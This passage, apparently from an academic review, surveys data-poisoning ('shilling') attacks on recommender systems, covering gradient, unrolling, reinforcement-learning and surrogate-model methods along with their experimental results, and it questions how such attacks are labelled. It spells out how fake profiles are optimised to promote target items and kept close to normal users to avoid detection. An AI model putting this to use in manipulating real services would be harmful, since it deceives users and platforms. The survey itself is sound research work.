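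The attack worked even with this approximation. Li and colleagues tested it on a MovieLens set with 138,000 users and 20 million ratings, shifted to a scale from −2 to 2. When they demoted a film with an average predicted rating of 0.8, they could lower it to around −0.3, or to about −0.1 if the attacker also tried to leave other predictions unchanged. The optimised fake users did better than "uniform" ones, which gave random ratings to random items. This baseline is weak, and the result doesn't show how the method compares with the average or bandwagon attack.

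### Keeping fake users close to normal behaviour

Projected gradient ascent starts by choosing items at random, which real users do not do. Li and colleagues used a paired t-test to compare the items that fake and real users had rated, and found a significant difference (p < 0.05).

They therefore designed a second version that balances the attack against normality. It gives a set of fake ratings the value

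β × (the attacker's score) − the sum of (rating − item's mean)² / (2 × item's variance),

where the means and variances come from real users and β sets the balance. A small β keeps the fake ratings close to what real users give each item, and a large β favours the attack. The attacker then draws fake ratings at random, with a probability proportional to the exponential of this value, so that ratings with a high value are likely but no single profile is certain. Drawing them exactly is impractical because every evaluation requires training the recommender. Li and colleagues approximate it by a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes repeated steps up the gradient and adds a little random noise to each one.

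During this process, every fake user has a rating for every item. At the end, the attacker keeps each fake user's B ratings furthest from zero, drops the rest, and clips the remaining ratings to the allowed range. This probably favours popular films, because Li and colleagues' formula for an item's mean divides by the total number of users, including those who have not rated the item. If blanks count as zero, rarely rated films have means close to zero, so the attacker keeps few of their fake ratings.

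With β at 0.6, the t-test no longer showed a significant difference (p ≈ 0.7), and the attack was only slightly weaker. The fake users may still be detectable, because this was only one test and it looked only at which items they rated.

### What changes for nuclear-norm minimization

Li and colleagues also attacked a factorization method that doesn't fix the number of factors in advance. It fills in the whole table of predictions, X, by minimising the squared error on the known ratings plus a penalty on the table's nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, each of which measures the strength of one pattern in the table. The penalty reduces weak patterns to zero and leaves a few strong ones, so the table is much like those that short embeddings produce.

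In one respect this makes the attacker's work easier. The training problem is convex, so any minimum that training finds is as low as the problem allows, whereas alternating minimization can settle on a solution that is not the best one. The difficulty is that the nuclear norm has kinks at points where a pattern's strength reaches zero, and it has no single slope there. The attacker has to replace "the slope is zero" with a looser condition that allows a range of slopes. Writing the table in terms of its patterns, Li and colleagues obtain, for each known rating,

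r(k, i) = u(k)ᵀ (Σ + λI) v(i) + λ w(k, i),

where Σ holds the strengths of the patterns, λ is the size of the penalty, and w is a leftover term that the looser condition allows. The prediction itself is u(k)ᵀ Σ v(i), so the other terms are the part of the rating that the penalty keeps the model from fitting.

The attacker then differentiates these equations instead of the earlier ones. There may be too few equations to determine an embedding, or so many that they conflict, so Li and colleagues add a small smoothing term that guarantees a single solution. They also calculate how the strengths in Σ respond to each fake rating. The rest of the attack stays the same. Because this version requires more computation, they tested it on only 1,000 users and 1,700 films, with broadly similar results.

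### Differentiating through every step of training

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, argued that Li and colleagues and three later groups had computed the gradient incorrectly. In the notation of the attacker's problem, F is the false data, θ the trained parameters and A the attack loss. The chain rule splits the gradient into two parts:

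total effect of F on A = direct effect of F on A, with θ held fixed + (effect of θ on A) × (effect of F on θ).

According to Tang and colleagues, all four groups ignored the second part. This is slightly unfair to Li and colleagues, whose formula includes the effect of a fake rating on the final refit of the items' embeddings. But the formula omits the effect on every earlier refit, and therefore on the users' embeddings.

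Many recommenders compute predictions from learned embeddings alone, so fake ratings affect the predictions only by changing the embeddings during training. Most models with embeddings train by gradient descent, which starts from arbitrary parameters and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the training loss. An attacker who ignores the effect of fake ratings on training gets a gradient of zero, which gives no direction for improving the attack.

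Tang and colleagues recover the missing part by treating training as one long formula and differentiating all of it, a technique known as unrolling. Each step of gradient descent has the form

θ(s) = θ(s−1) − α × (slope of the training loss at θ(s−1)),

where α is the step size. The false data influences θ(s) in two ways: it affects the slope at this step, and it has already affected θ(s−1). If D(s) is the sensitivity of the parameters to the false data after s steps, then

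D(s) = (I − αH) D(s−1) − αM,

where H describes how the slope changes with the parameters and M how it changes with the false data.

In the one-factor example, the sensitivity builds up over successive training steps. With L = 1, x = 1 and α = 0.1, each step replaces v by 0.4v + 1.4, and the sensitivity of v to the fake user's rating of the target after s steps is D(s) = 0.4 D(s−1) + 0.2. It is 0.2 after one step, 0.28 after two and 0.312 after three, and it approaches 0.333, the value given by the exact formula. Treating training as a single step would underestimate the effect by 40%.

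Looking only one training step ahead can also push the attack in the wrong direction. Starting from the clean model, where v is 1, one step with a fake user of factor x gives v = 1 + x − 0.2x², which is largest when x is 2.5. An attacker using this estimate would therefore rate the filler 5. After full training, that choice leaves v at 1.76, while a rating of 2 would have raised it to 2.33. A large x produces a big first step because the model's initial prediction is well below the fake rating of 5. But when x is 2.5, the prediction reaches 5 at v = 2, and above that point training on the fake rating lowers v.

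### What the exact gradient costs and gains

Computing the full gradient requires the parameters from every training step, so memory use grows with the number of steps multiplied by the size of the model. The extra computing time grows in the same way, and the attacker has to repeat the computation for every update of the false data. One of the models that Tang and colleagues used has 128 numbers for each of about 27,000 users and places, or 3.5 million in all. At four bytes per number, storing 100 steps would take about 1.4 gigabytes. With the same settings, a service with 100 million users would need about 5 terabytes for the users' embeddings alone.

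Tang and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items. The recommender was a weighted matrix factorization, which learns from clicks instead of ratings and gives clicks more weight than blanks. It trained for 100 steps, and the attacker updated the fake clicks 50 times. Their attack loss uses each user's predicted scores, and is the sum over real users of

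−log [exp(score of the target) / the sum of exp(score) over all items].

It falls when the target's score rises relative to other items' scores, which determines the target's place in a ranked list. Li and colleagues' score, like prediction shift, depends only on the predictions for the target.

The attack raised the target's HR@10 to 0.568. When Tang and colleagues differentiated through only the last five of the 100 training steps, the attack used a twentieth of the memory and HR@10 reached 0.368, about 65% of the first result. Both results used an attack size of 11%, far larger than in most studies, and Tang and colleagues warn that the ratio between the two results may differ for other data and models.

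Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an autoencoder that takes an item's clicks as input, so the false data also directly affects the predictions. Adding many unrolled steps made the attack much stronger than using the direct effect alone, but differentiating through all 100 steps did not give the best result. They suggest that the problem has many local optima, and that a slightly inaccurate gradient can help the attacker escape a poor one.

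They also tested the attack on Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, using 131 fake users (1% of the number of real ones) and differentiating through the last 10% of training steps. The aim was to get any of five target places into a user's top 50 recommendations. The table gives the results when the victim model was also a weighted matrix factorization.

| Popularity of the target places | HR@50 before | HR@50 after |
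|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.101 | 0.141 |
| Next 20% | 0.035 | 0.059 |
| Next 25% | 0.007 | 0.029 |
| Bottom 50% | 0.0005 | 0.018 |

After the attack, places in the bottom half by popularity reached 37 times as many people as before, while the most popular places reached 1.4 times as many. Tang and colleagues conclude that unpopular places are harder to promote, which is true only of the absolute increase.

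The Gowalla experiments provide less evidence that the exact gradient improves the attack. The attack with unrolled steps usually did much better than one using Li and colleagues' kind of gradient, but the two also trained their factorization models by different methods, so the comparison does not isolate the gradient's effect. The autoencoder comparison is cleaner because only the number of unrolled steps differed, and unrolling gave no improvement against most victim models.

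Later work nevertheless adopted the method, usually under the name RevAdv, and Xie and colleagues still use it in 2026 as a base for new attacks. They tested it on MovieLens 1M with 1% fake users and a weighted matrix factorization as the victim. The share of users with a target in their top 20 was 6.1% before any attack, 6.7% after Li and colleagues' attack and 7.4% after RevAdv. On Gowalla it was 1.19%, 1.28% and 1.35%. RevAdv's gain was about twice that of Li and colleagues' attack on both datasets, although some of the difference may come from RevAdv's attack loss.

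The idea of differentiating backwards through training came from outside recommender research, and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) dates its first use for poisoning neural networks to 2017. Recent attacks on recommenders often use a version that needs less computation. In *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, Wang and Du (2025) train a network to produce fake profiles that match user details such as age and occupation. They write that the attacker would ideally retrain the recommender after each batch of fake profiles and then differentiate through one step. They found that continuing from the recommender's earlier training for several more steps gave comparable results with much less computation.

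### Turning the solution into valid ratings and clicks

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but a site accepts only whole stars or clicks. An attacker who calculates that a filler should get 2.14 stars has to submit a 2. In the one-factor example, this rounding lowers v only from 2.34 to 2.33. Converting the values to clicks is harder, because the only choices are 0 and 1, and the attacker must also decide which items to leave out.

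Attackers usually let the fake ratings vary continuously during the optimisation and convert them to whole numbers afterwards. Fang and colleagues did this in their random-walk attack. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* adds a penalty on the total of a fake user's ratings, which pushes most of them towards zero. The attacker then keeps the n largest as fillers and converts them to whole numbers. Li and colleagues limit the range of the ratings and the number of items, but their definition of a valid attack does not require whole numbers, so it may allow fake ratings that no site would accept.

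For click data, Tang and colleagues apply a threshold after every update, turning values of 0.2 or more into clicks and lower values into blanks. They suggest trying several thresholds and keeping the one that gives the strongest attack. A threshold of 0.2 makes clicks easier to add than to remove, because a single update can add a click by raising a blank by 0.2 but can remove one only by lowering it by more than 0.8. Smaller changes disappear because the next round starts again from 0 or 1.

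A threshold also puts no limit on how many items a fake user clicks. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, criticise Tang and colleagues for ignoring this, because some shops accept a rating only after a purchase, so every extra item costs money. Xie and colleagues set a limit by keeping only each fake user's N highest values as clicks. If four items have values of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 and N is 2, this method keeps the first two, whereas a threshold of 0.2 would keep three.

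An attacker can also use the optimisation only to choose the fillers. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019), the attacker picks the items with the highest optimised values, then discards those values and draws each rating from a normal distribution fitted to real users' ratings of that item. This makes the fake users look more ordinary, but the attacker loses any advantage from the exact ratings, which in the one-factor example was the difference between 1.76 and 2.33.

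All of these methods convert the values by a fixed rule. Leg-UP, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2022 as a successor to AUSH, optimises the conversion too. A neural network produces a continuous value for each item, and a final layer turns it into one to five stars using cut-off points learned separately for each fake user. One fake user might need a value of 3.2 to give four stars and another 3.8, just as some real people rate more generously than others. The steps between whole stars have no useful slope, so during training Leg-UP replaces them with an approximation that does. This lets the optimisation account for the effect of rounding, whereas AUSH rounded its ratings at the end.

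## Which kind is an attack that learns from a substitute model or from the recommender's responses?

An attacker who does not know a recommender's equations can still tailor false data to it, either by injecting some data and watching what it then recommends or by practising on a surrogate model. Several researchers call such attacks "model-agnostic", although the false data may be closely tailored to one model. The confusion arises because "agnostic" has three meanings.

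### Three meanings of "agnostic"

Nguyen and colleagues describe model-agnostic attacks in all three ways in their survey. They write that these attacks ignore the underlying model, which is about how the attacker designs the false data, and that such attacks can be run against any recommender, which is about where the attacks work. They also contrast these attacks with ones based on knowledge of the victim's algorithm, which is about what the attacker has to know.

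The average attack is model-agnostic in all three senses because the attacker designs it without a model in mind, can use it on any site that takes ratings, and needs no information about the algorithm. Li and colleagues' attack on matrix factorization isn't agnostic in any of these senses, because its formulas come from one algorithm's training equations. Most attacks since 2020 are agnostic in some senses but not others.

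The second meaning is the least useful because an attacker can submit any fake ratings to any site, and how well they work there is a matter of degree. Nguyen and colleagues report that UNAttack, which was designed for neighbour-based recommenders, also succeeds against neural ones. The random attack was not designed for any particular model, yet it barely changed the predictions of Lam and Riedl's item-item recommender.

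### Learning from the victim's responses

Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PoisonRec*, treated the victim as a sealed box that returns a score. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and comes to favour the ones that earn a higher reward. The attack runs as a loop:

1. State: the agent takes in the items that its fake users have clicked so far.
2. Action: it chooses the next item to click.
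3. Injection: the attacker adds the finished sequences of clicks to the recommender's data.
4. Retraining: the recommender trains on the real and false data together.
5. Reward: the attacker measures how often the recommender now shows the target items, and the agent adjusts the probabilities of its choices.

Step 2 is hard when the catalogue has thousands of items, because the agent cannot try them all. PoisonRec therefore arranges the items in a binary tree, and the agent reaches an item through a series of left-or-right choices. Twelve choices can pick out one item among 4,096.

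Suppose the agent can pair the target with either a best-seller or a cult film, and at first chooses each half the time. If the cult film leads to 90 appearances of the target and the best-seller to 30, the agent will choose the cult film more often. Another recommender might reverse those rewards, and the same program would then learn to choose the best-seller, so the program is model-agnostic but the clicks it ends up with are specific to the recommender.

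Song and colleagues tested PoisonRec on eight recommendation algorithms and four datasets, and reported good results on various systems. This is evidence that the procedure works on many models, but not that one set of fake clicks works on all eight, because the agent learns a strategy for the system it attacks.

PoisonRec needs no description of the model, but it must repeatedly observe the model's results. In *Reverse Attack* (2021), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues object that attackers can rarely find out how often a site recommended an item in a given period. CopyAttack, from *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (2020), uses "pretend users", which are accounts that the attacker controls, and its reward is the hit ratio in their recommendation lists.

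The reward also contains little information. KGAttack, from *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (2022), injects a batch of fake profiles into the victim and gives them all the same reward, so the agent can learn which profiles helped only by comparing many batches. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of attacks and defences, lists low data efficiency and unstable learning as remaining problems with reinforcement learning attacks.

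Each round would also be slow on a live service. In *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) say a single retraining takes from a few hours to days, and they assume the attacker does not know when it happens.

Attackers can also use the victim's responses without reinforcement learning. *AlignPoison* (2026) describes an attack on generative recommenders, which produce a recommendation piece by piece. Each fake history consists of a run of items, then a trigger item, then the target, so that the recommender suggests the target to people who have just chosen the trigger. The attacker queries the clean recommender to score possible runs, then divides a fixed number of fake histories among them according to their scores. This black-box attack doesn't require knowledge of the model's parameters, but it still exploits the way one type of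 recommender generates its output.

### Practising on a surrogate

Agate and colleagues (2025) avoid most of the waiting by training their agent on a substitute model. They assume that the attacker has real user profiles from another service whose catalogue overlaps with the target's, as Netflix's does with MovieLens's.

The attack first shortens the list of profiles. A neural network gives each user an embedding, and training moves users who have rated the same target item closer together and users with nothing in common further apart. The attacker then looks for the cluster that contains users who have rated the targets and adds other users close to them.

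The agent works through this list. At each step it picks a profile and adds, removes or changes a rating. Its state consists of the fake profiles injected so far, the target items and the users it is meant to influence. Its reward is the percentage change in HR@K among those users.

The agent learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much its behaviour can change in one update. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and let the advantage G be how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. PPO maximises the average of

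the smaller of ρ × G and clip(ρ) × G,

where clip(ρ) keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the agent had a probability of 0.10 of making an edit that turned out well. Raising that probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further brings no extra gain in that update. One lucky result therefore has a limited effect on the strategy.

The surrogate was a simple matrix factorization model. Agate and colleagues trained the agent for 1.5 million steps across 15 parallel simulations and limited fake profiles to 5% of users. If a live service took an hour to retrain at each step, the same training would take 171 years.

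They then attacked two other recommenders, neural matrix factorization and Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR), which trains a model to score the items a user chose above those the user did not. With 3% fake profiles, their attack reached a hit ratio of about 0.25 on neural matrix factorization, compared with 0.095 when fake users linked the target to popular items and 0.02 when the attacker injected randomly chosen profiles. Adding more profiles brought diminishing returns.

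Agate and colleagues conclude that success on two "architecturally distinct" models confirms that the attack is model-agnostic. The evidence is weak because both victims closely resemble the surrogate. Neural matrix factorization has a branch that multiplies embeddings as the surrogate does, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues class BPR as a matrix factorization method. A neighbour-based or graph-based victim would have been a harder test. The comparison also includes only simple, hand-made attacks, so it cannot show how the agent compares with an attack computed for the victim's own training process.

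Agate and colleagues write that the agent learns only from the surrogate, but they also describe a final phase in which the agent observes the victim's recommendations and updates its strategy. If the results include that phase, some of the attack's success comes from adapting to the victim.

### Several surrogates at once

LOKI, the attack that Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a group of surrogate models instead of one. Each model ranks the items, and a weighted average of the ranks gives the group's ranking. The reasoning is that if two recommenders give similar results on the same data, false data that works on one should work on the other.

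LOKI's agent chooses among groups of similar items, and the attacker then draws individual items from the chosen group. To avoid retraining the surrogates after every attempt, LOKI estimates the effect of each fake example with an influence function:

change in θ ≈ −(1/N) × H⁻¹ × (slope of the training loss on the new example).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, N is the number of training examples, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The formula treats the new example as a tiny change to a large dataset.

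In the one-factor example of matrix factorization, with a fake user's factor of 1.07 and a penalty L of 1, this is safe with 100 real raters but not with one. With 100 raters, the formula gives a rise in the prediction of 0.0305, close to the true rise of 0.0302. With one rater, it gives 2.10, while the true rise is 1.34.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested LOKI on data about Amazon beauty products, with 22,363 users and 12,101 items. The fake users made up 3% of the total, or about 670 accounts, and each performed 15 actions. Since the average product had 12 real purchases or reviews, fake users could easily outnumber a target's real users, and the formula is least reliable when they do.

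The attack aimed to show 20 target products to 20 chosen users. Its display rate was the share of those users who saw the targets in their top ten. On average, this rate was still more than eight times that of the best hand-made attack. Against a factorization model that also learns which items follow each other, the rate was 0.055, or about one user in 18.

It is unclear how blind this test was. Zhang, Li and colleagues say they left one model out to serve as the victim, but in the same passage they describe the simulator as the aggregation of all the methods. If the simulator included the victim's algorithm, the attacker had trained against the same algorithm it was later tested on.

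LOKI's attacker does not need to know the victim's algorithm but does need the full history of every user. Agate and colleagues point out that the matrix H also makes the attack too computationally demanding for large neural models such as transformers.

Leg-UP also moves towards dependence on a model because, unlike its predecessor AUSH, it trains its generator partly on how well the fake profiles promote the target in a surrogate model. Nguyen and colleagues list both as model-agnostic.

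### Copying the victim

A surrogate model chosen in advance resembles the victim recommender only as far as the attacker guessed correctly. The attacker can make the surrogate more similar by training it on the victim's recommendations.

Yue and colleagues did this in 2021 with sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. The attacker submits sequences of items, records the recommendations, and trains a new model to reproduce them, a technique called knowledge distillation. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes this as turning an opaque victim into a transparent surrogate, which the attacker can work on without using up a limited number of queries. Distillation copies the model's behaviour, and the copy's parameters may be quite different, although Nguyen and colleagues write that the attack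 extracts the model's parameters.

The attack in *Reverse Attack* copies less of the recommender. Its surrogate contains only items, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. The attacker records which items the site recommends together and trains the surrogate to place those items close to each other. The attacker then calculates how the embeddings would have to shift to bring the target closer to many other items, with a penalty on large shifts. The attacker uses these shifts to estimate how often each pair of items would have to appear together in the data, and adds fake users to supply the missing pairs. The attack works through co-occurrence, as hand-made attacks do, but uses the surrogate to determine which pairs are worth adding.

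In tests on nine algorithms, the surrogate reproduced at least 70% of the victim's top five or top ten recommendations. For data from real websites, the match ranged from 50% for a sample across Amazon's whole catalogue to 97% for Airbnb listings in Manhattan. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues ran the attacks only on offline data.

The results fell between those of hand-made and fully tailored attacks. In tests on MovieLens 100K with 5% fake users, against three matrix factorization methods, the target items took 25% to 30% of the places in top-ten lists. They took 11% to 14% after the bandwagon attack and 27% to 37% after Li and colleagues' two attacks.

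Zhang, Yuan and colleagues nevertheless claim in their introduction to outperform white-box attacks. They count the random, average and bandwagon attacks as white-box because they use facts about the items, such as popularity. Most researchers would call those attacks model-agnostic. The same attack can thus be "white-box" in one paper and "agnostic" in another, depending on whether the label describes what the attacker knows about the data or about the model.

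### Nguyen and colleagues' table

Nguyen and colleagues' table of attacks mixes the three meanings. At least seven of the twelve attacks they call model-agnostic fit their false data to a recommender: PoisonRec, CopyAttack, KGAttack, LOKI, Leg-UP, Reverse Attack and Tang and colleagues' attack, which differentiates through a surrogate's training.

LOKI is listed as model-intrinsic in its 2020 conference version and as model-agnostic in its journal version, *LOKI*, although both describe the same agent trained on the same kind of simulator. Reverse Attack and Yue and colleagues' model extraction are also classified differently, though both copy the victim model from its recommendations. Yue and colleagues attack only sequential recommenders, which may explain the difference if "model-agnostic" means "usable on any model", but it would not explain the two entries for LOKI.

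The formulas don't settle which kind these attacks are. The model-agnostic formula only minimises the change to the ratings, so taken literally, its best attack promotes nothing, whereas the model-intrinsic formula includes the attacker's objective. The formulas therefore separate attacks with a goal from attacks without one, but every attack in the table has a goal. PoisonRec's entire reward depends on the target items, and even AUSH has a shilling loss.

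These labels affect the evidence for the claim that agnostic attacks have limited effectiveness. LOKI achieved eight times the display rate of the best hand-made attack, which counts against the claim if LOKI is agnostic but supports it if LOKI is intrinsic.

### Other ways to sort attacks

Attacks can also be grouped by whether the attacker produces the false data with heuristic rules (as in the average attack), a neural network (AUSH) or a gradient (Li and colleagues' attack). This grouping is a poor guide to how much an attack depends on the victim, and newer attacks combine the methods. LOKI, for example, trains a neural agent with rewards that come from a gradient calculation. Nguyen and colleagues use only two groups, "classic heuristic" and "AI-based", and put Li and colleagues' gradient method in the first.

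Wang, Gao and colleagues propose three categories of attack. Component-specific attacks exploit a particular type of input, model or training objective. Goal-driven attacks differ in what the attacker wants, such as promoting an item or spoiling the whole service. Capability-probing attacks test what an attacker can do with limited knowledge, money or ability to avoid detection. The formulas for all three are the same nested optimisation with different parts emphasised.

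The categories therefore describe different aspects of an attack, and one attack can belong to several. PoisonRec is component-specific because it exploits sequences of behaviour, and goal-driven because it maximises how often the target appears. LOKI is component-specific for the same reason, and capability-probing because its surrogates let the attacker avoid interacting with the victim. Wang, Gao and colleagues call the categories "interconnected rather than isolated". The scheme is a useful checklist for describing an attack, but it does not measure how closely the false data fits the victim.

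### Two kinds or a scale?

The two-way division can be kept with a stricter test, which counts an attack as tailored if its false data would have been different had the attacker used a different recommender to produce it. PoisonRec, the PPO attack, LOKI, Leg-UP and both copying attacks meet this test, so they are all tailored attacks, regardless of how their papers classify them. The average attack and AUSH do not meet it. The test is easy to apply and suits experiments on what an attacker gains by using a model at all.

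However, it groups very different attacks together. Li and colleagues' attacker knows everything about the victim but still has to train a private copy of it to compute the attack, and that copy is in effect a perfect surrogate. Huang and colleagues tailor their attack to neural recommenders and also train a surrogate. They report that the attack remains effective when they do not know the victim's architecture. A tailored attack and a surrogate-based one may therefore differ only in how well the attacker's model matches the victim, which can be expressed on a scale.

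| What the attacker fits the false data to | Examples | Nguyen and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|
| No recommender | Average attack, AUSH | Agnostic |
| One or more surrogates chosen in advance | Leg-UP, Tang and colleagues' attack, LOKI | Agnostic, but LOKI is also listed as intrinsic |
| A copy trained on the victim's recommendations | Reverse Attack, model extraction | Agnostic for the first, intrinsic for the second |
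| The victim itself, through its responses | PoisonRec, CopyAttack, KGAttack | Agnostic |
| The victim's known training equations | Li and colleagues' attack | Intrinsic |

The scale has its own weakness, because an attacker who knows more about the model does not always produce an attack that fits it better. An attacker using PoisonRec knows almost nothing about the model, but after enough rounds the fake clicks may suit it better than clicks computed on a poor surrogate. The fit also depends on the victim. The profiles that Agate and colleagues' agent learns to make on a matrix factorization model are close to tailored if the victim also uses matrix factorization, but they are tailored to the wrong model if the victim compares neighbours instead.

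## How much stronger is an attack on the model it was built for?

In principle, an attacker who knows the victim model exactly can always do at least as well as an agnostic attacker with the same data and number of fake users, because they can copy the agnostic attacker's profiles. But real tailored attacks only approximate the best solution, so it takes experiments to show whether they beat agnostic attacks and by how much.

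In 2018, Fang and colleagues computed fake users to attack one particular recommender. They compared these with fake users from model-agnostic attacks, first on that recommender and then on a different one.

### The attack on a random-walk recommender

The victim scores items by p(u), the long-run share of time that a random walk from user u spends at each point:

p(u) = (1 − α) × Q × p(u) + α × e(u),

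where Q holds the probabilities of stepping from each point to its neighbours, e(u) is 1 at the user's own point and 0 elsewhere, and α is the restart probability, the chance of jumping back to u at each step. The walk follows a line with a probability proportional to its rating. From a user who gave one film a 5 and another a 1, it goes to the first film five times out of six.

The attacker wants the highest possible hit ratio, but the hit ratio gives a gradient nothing to work with. A small change in one fake rating usually leaves everyone's top ten as it was, so the slope is zero. Fang and colleagues therefore replace it with a smooth ranking loss. For each real user u who has not rated the target t, the loss is

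the sum over the items i in u's top ten of 1 / (1 + exp(−[p(u, i) − p(u, t)] / b)).

Each term is close to 1 if item i is far ahead of the target, 0.5 if they are level, and close to 0 if the target is far ahead. The curve is steepest where they are level, so the attack gains most from users whose lists the target has almost entered. The setting b determines how close counts as "almost". The attacker adds up the loss over all these users, plus a penalty on large fake ratings, and creates the fake users one at a time:

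1. Let the next fake user's ratings vary continuously, and adjust them by gradient descent to reduce the loss. Differentiating the equation for p(u) shows how each fake rating would shift the walk.
2. Give the target the top rating, and keep the ten other items with the largest values as fillers.
3. Discard the values themselves, and draw each filler's rating from a normal distribution fitted to real users' ratings of that item.
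4. Add the finished fake user to the graph and start on the next one.

The attacker designs each new fake user to account for the earlier ones. If the first few have already put the target into horror fans' recommendation lists, the loss for those people is low, and the next fake user can reduce the total loss more by changing other people's lists. But the attacker never revises the earlier profiles, so the final set may not be the best possible.

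### Results on the recommender it was built for

Fang and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens 100K and on an Amazon video dataset with 5,073 users, 10,843 items and only 48,843 ratings. They compared it with the random, average and bandwagon attacks, and with an existing attack tailored to co-visit recommenders. The table shows HR@10 averaged over ten targets. "Unpopular" targets had at most five ratings.

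| Data and targets | Attack size | No attack | Best agnostic attack | Co-visit attack | Random-walk attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, random | 1% | 0.0022 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0069 |
| | 3% | 0.0022 | 0.0038 | 0.0037 | 0.0134 |
| | 5% | 0.0022 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0168 |
| MovieLens, unpopular | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0042 |
| | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0104 |
| | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.0027 | 0.0131 |
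| Amazon video, random | 1% | 0.0019 | 0.0397 | 0.0378 | 0.0625 |
| | 3% | 0.0019 | 0.1472 | 0.1460 | 0.1828 |
| | 5% | 0.0019 | 0.2775 | 0.2688 | 0.2966 |
| Amazon video, unpopular | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0323 | 0.0313 | 0.0576 |
| | 3% | 0.0001 | 0.1358 | 0.1333 | 0.1727 |
| | 5% | 0.0001 | 0.2554 | 0.2579 | 0.2845 |

On MovieLens, with 3% fake users, the tailored attack's hit ratio for random targets was 3.5 times that of the best agnostic attack. The agnostic attacks did not work for unpopular films at any attack size. They worked well on the video data, where the tailored attack's hit ratio for random targets was 1.6 times that of the best agnostic attack with 1% fake users, but 1.07 times with 5%.

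The co-visit attack was tailored to a different algorithm, and that gained the attacker very little. On random targets it did no better than random profiles, though it did get unpopular films into a few people's lists on MovieLens.

These figures can also be used to check Lam and Riedl's version of the claim, that a tailored attack needs fewer resources for the same effect. On the video data, interpolating between the attack sizes suggests that 51 tailored accounts did as much for random targets as about 72 accounts running the average attack, and that 152 did as much as about 180. Tailoring therefore saved between 20 and 30 accounts in both cases, which is a much larger share of the smaller attack. It saved far more on MovieLens, where nine tailored accounts had a greater effect than 47 agnostic ones.

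### Why the gap depends on the data

Suppose a real user has rated d items, one of them a filler with m real ratings, and the fake user has rated n fillers. If all ratings count equally, a walk from the real user goes straight through the filler and the fake user to the target with probability

1/d × 1/(m + 1) × 1/(n + 1).

The average MovieLens user has rated 106 films and the average film has 59 ratings, so with ten fillers the probability is about 1 in 70,000. In the video data, the average user has rated 10 items and the average item has 5 ratings. The probability there is about 1 in 580, so a single link counts for roughly 120 times as much.

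When one link can be enough, the attacker mainly needs to link to as many people as possible, and choosing fillers at random achieves this once there are enough fake accounts. In the video data, someone with ten ratings has about a 37% chance of sharing an item with at least one of 51 fake users with random fillers, and about a 90% chance with 254. On MovieLens, a typical user shares films with many of the fake users anyway, but each link is so weak that it matters which ones the attacker strengthens. Fang and colleagues give a similar but less specific reason, that fake users can more easily resemble many real users when data is sparse.

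The formula also shows why choosing popular fillers doesn't reliably strengthen an attack on this recommender. A filler with nine real ratings gives each of those nine people a factor of 1/10, and one with 99 ratings gives each of 99 people a factor of 1/100. The total is nearly the same (0.9 and 0.99), so the popular filler only spreads it across more people. The better choice depends on how many other items those people have rated and how close the target already is to their top ten. The ranking loss measures this, but an agnostic attacker can't find it out.

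Extra fillers don't solve the problem either. Each one brings in more walks, but it also takes a share of the walks that leave the fake user, so a useless filler weakens the useful ones. When Fang and colleagues gave their own fake users more fillers, the hit ratio fell on MovieLens, while on the video data it rose and then fluctuated. They left the explanation to future work, but the calculation suggests that thin links still get the target into some lists when data is sparse, but not when it is dense.

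Similar waste occurs in other recommenders. In the one-factor matrix factorization example, a fake user who rated the filler 5 instead of 2 lost more than 40% of the possible rise in the target's prediction. Xie and colleagues, who attacked matrix factorization and neural models, say that hand-made attacks are weak because they do not directly optimise the attacker's goal and only make the target appear more often with other items. The researchers also found that adding items to fake profiles strengthened the attack up to a point and then weakened it, which they attributed to noise.

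### The same fake users on other recommenders

Fang and colleagues then tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about the victim. In their grey-box test, the attacker computed the fake users for a restart probability of 0.3 while the victim's value varied. The hit ratio was highest when the victim also used 0.3, but at other values it was still well above that of the other attacks.

In the black-box test, the victim was a matrix factorization model, and the random-walk attack lost most of its advantage. On MovieLens with 3% fake users, HR@10 for random targets was 0.0169 after the random-walk attack, 0.0144 after the agnostic attacks and 0.0104 without an attack. The random-walk attack's result was therefore 1.2 times that of the agnostic attacks, down from 3.5 times. On the video data, all the attacks scored between 0.414 and 0.416 with 1% fake users. With 5%, the average attack scored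 slightly higher than the random-walk attack, at 0.5895 against 0.5852.

On the video data, the choice of recommender mattered much more than the choice of attack. With 1% fake users, random profiles put the target in 41% of matrix factorization's top-ten lists, while the tailored attack put it in only 6% of the lists from the recommender it was designed for. Fang and colleagues suggest that matrix factorization works poorly on such sparse data, and that the fake users make the target one of the few items with many ratings. At 1%, the target receives 51 top ratings, while the average item has fewer than five ratings in total.

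### When an agnostic attack beats a tailored one

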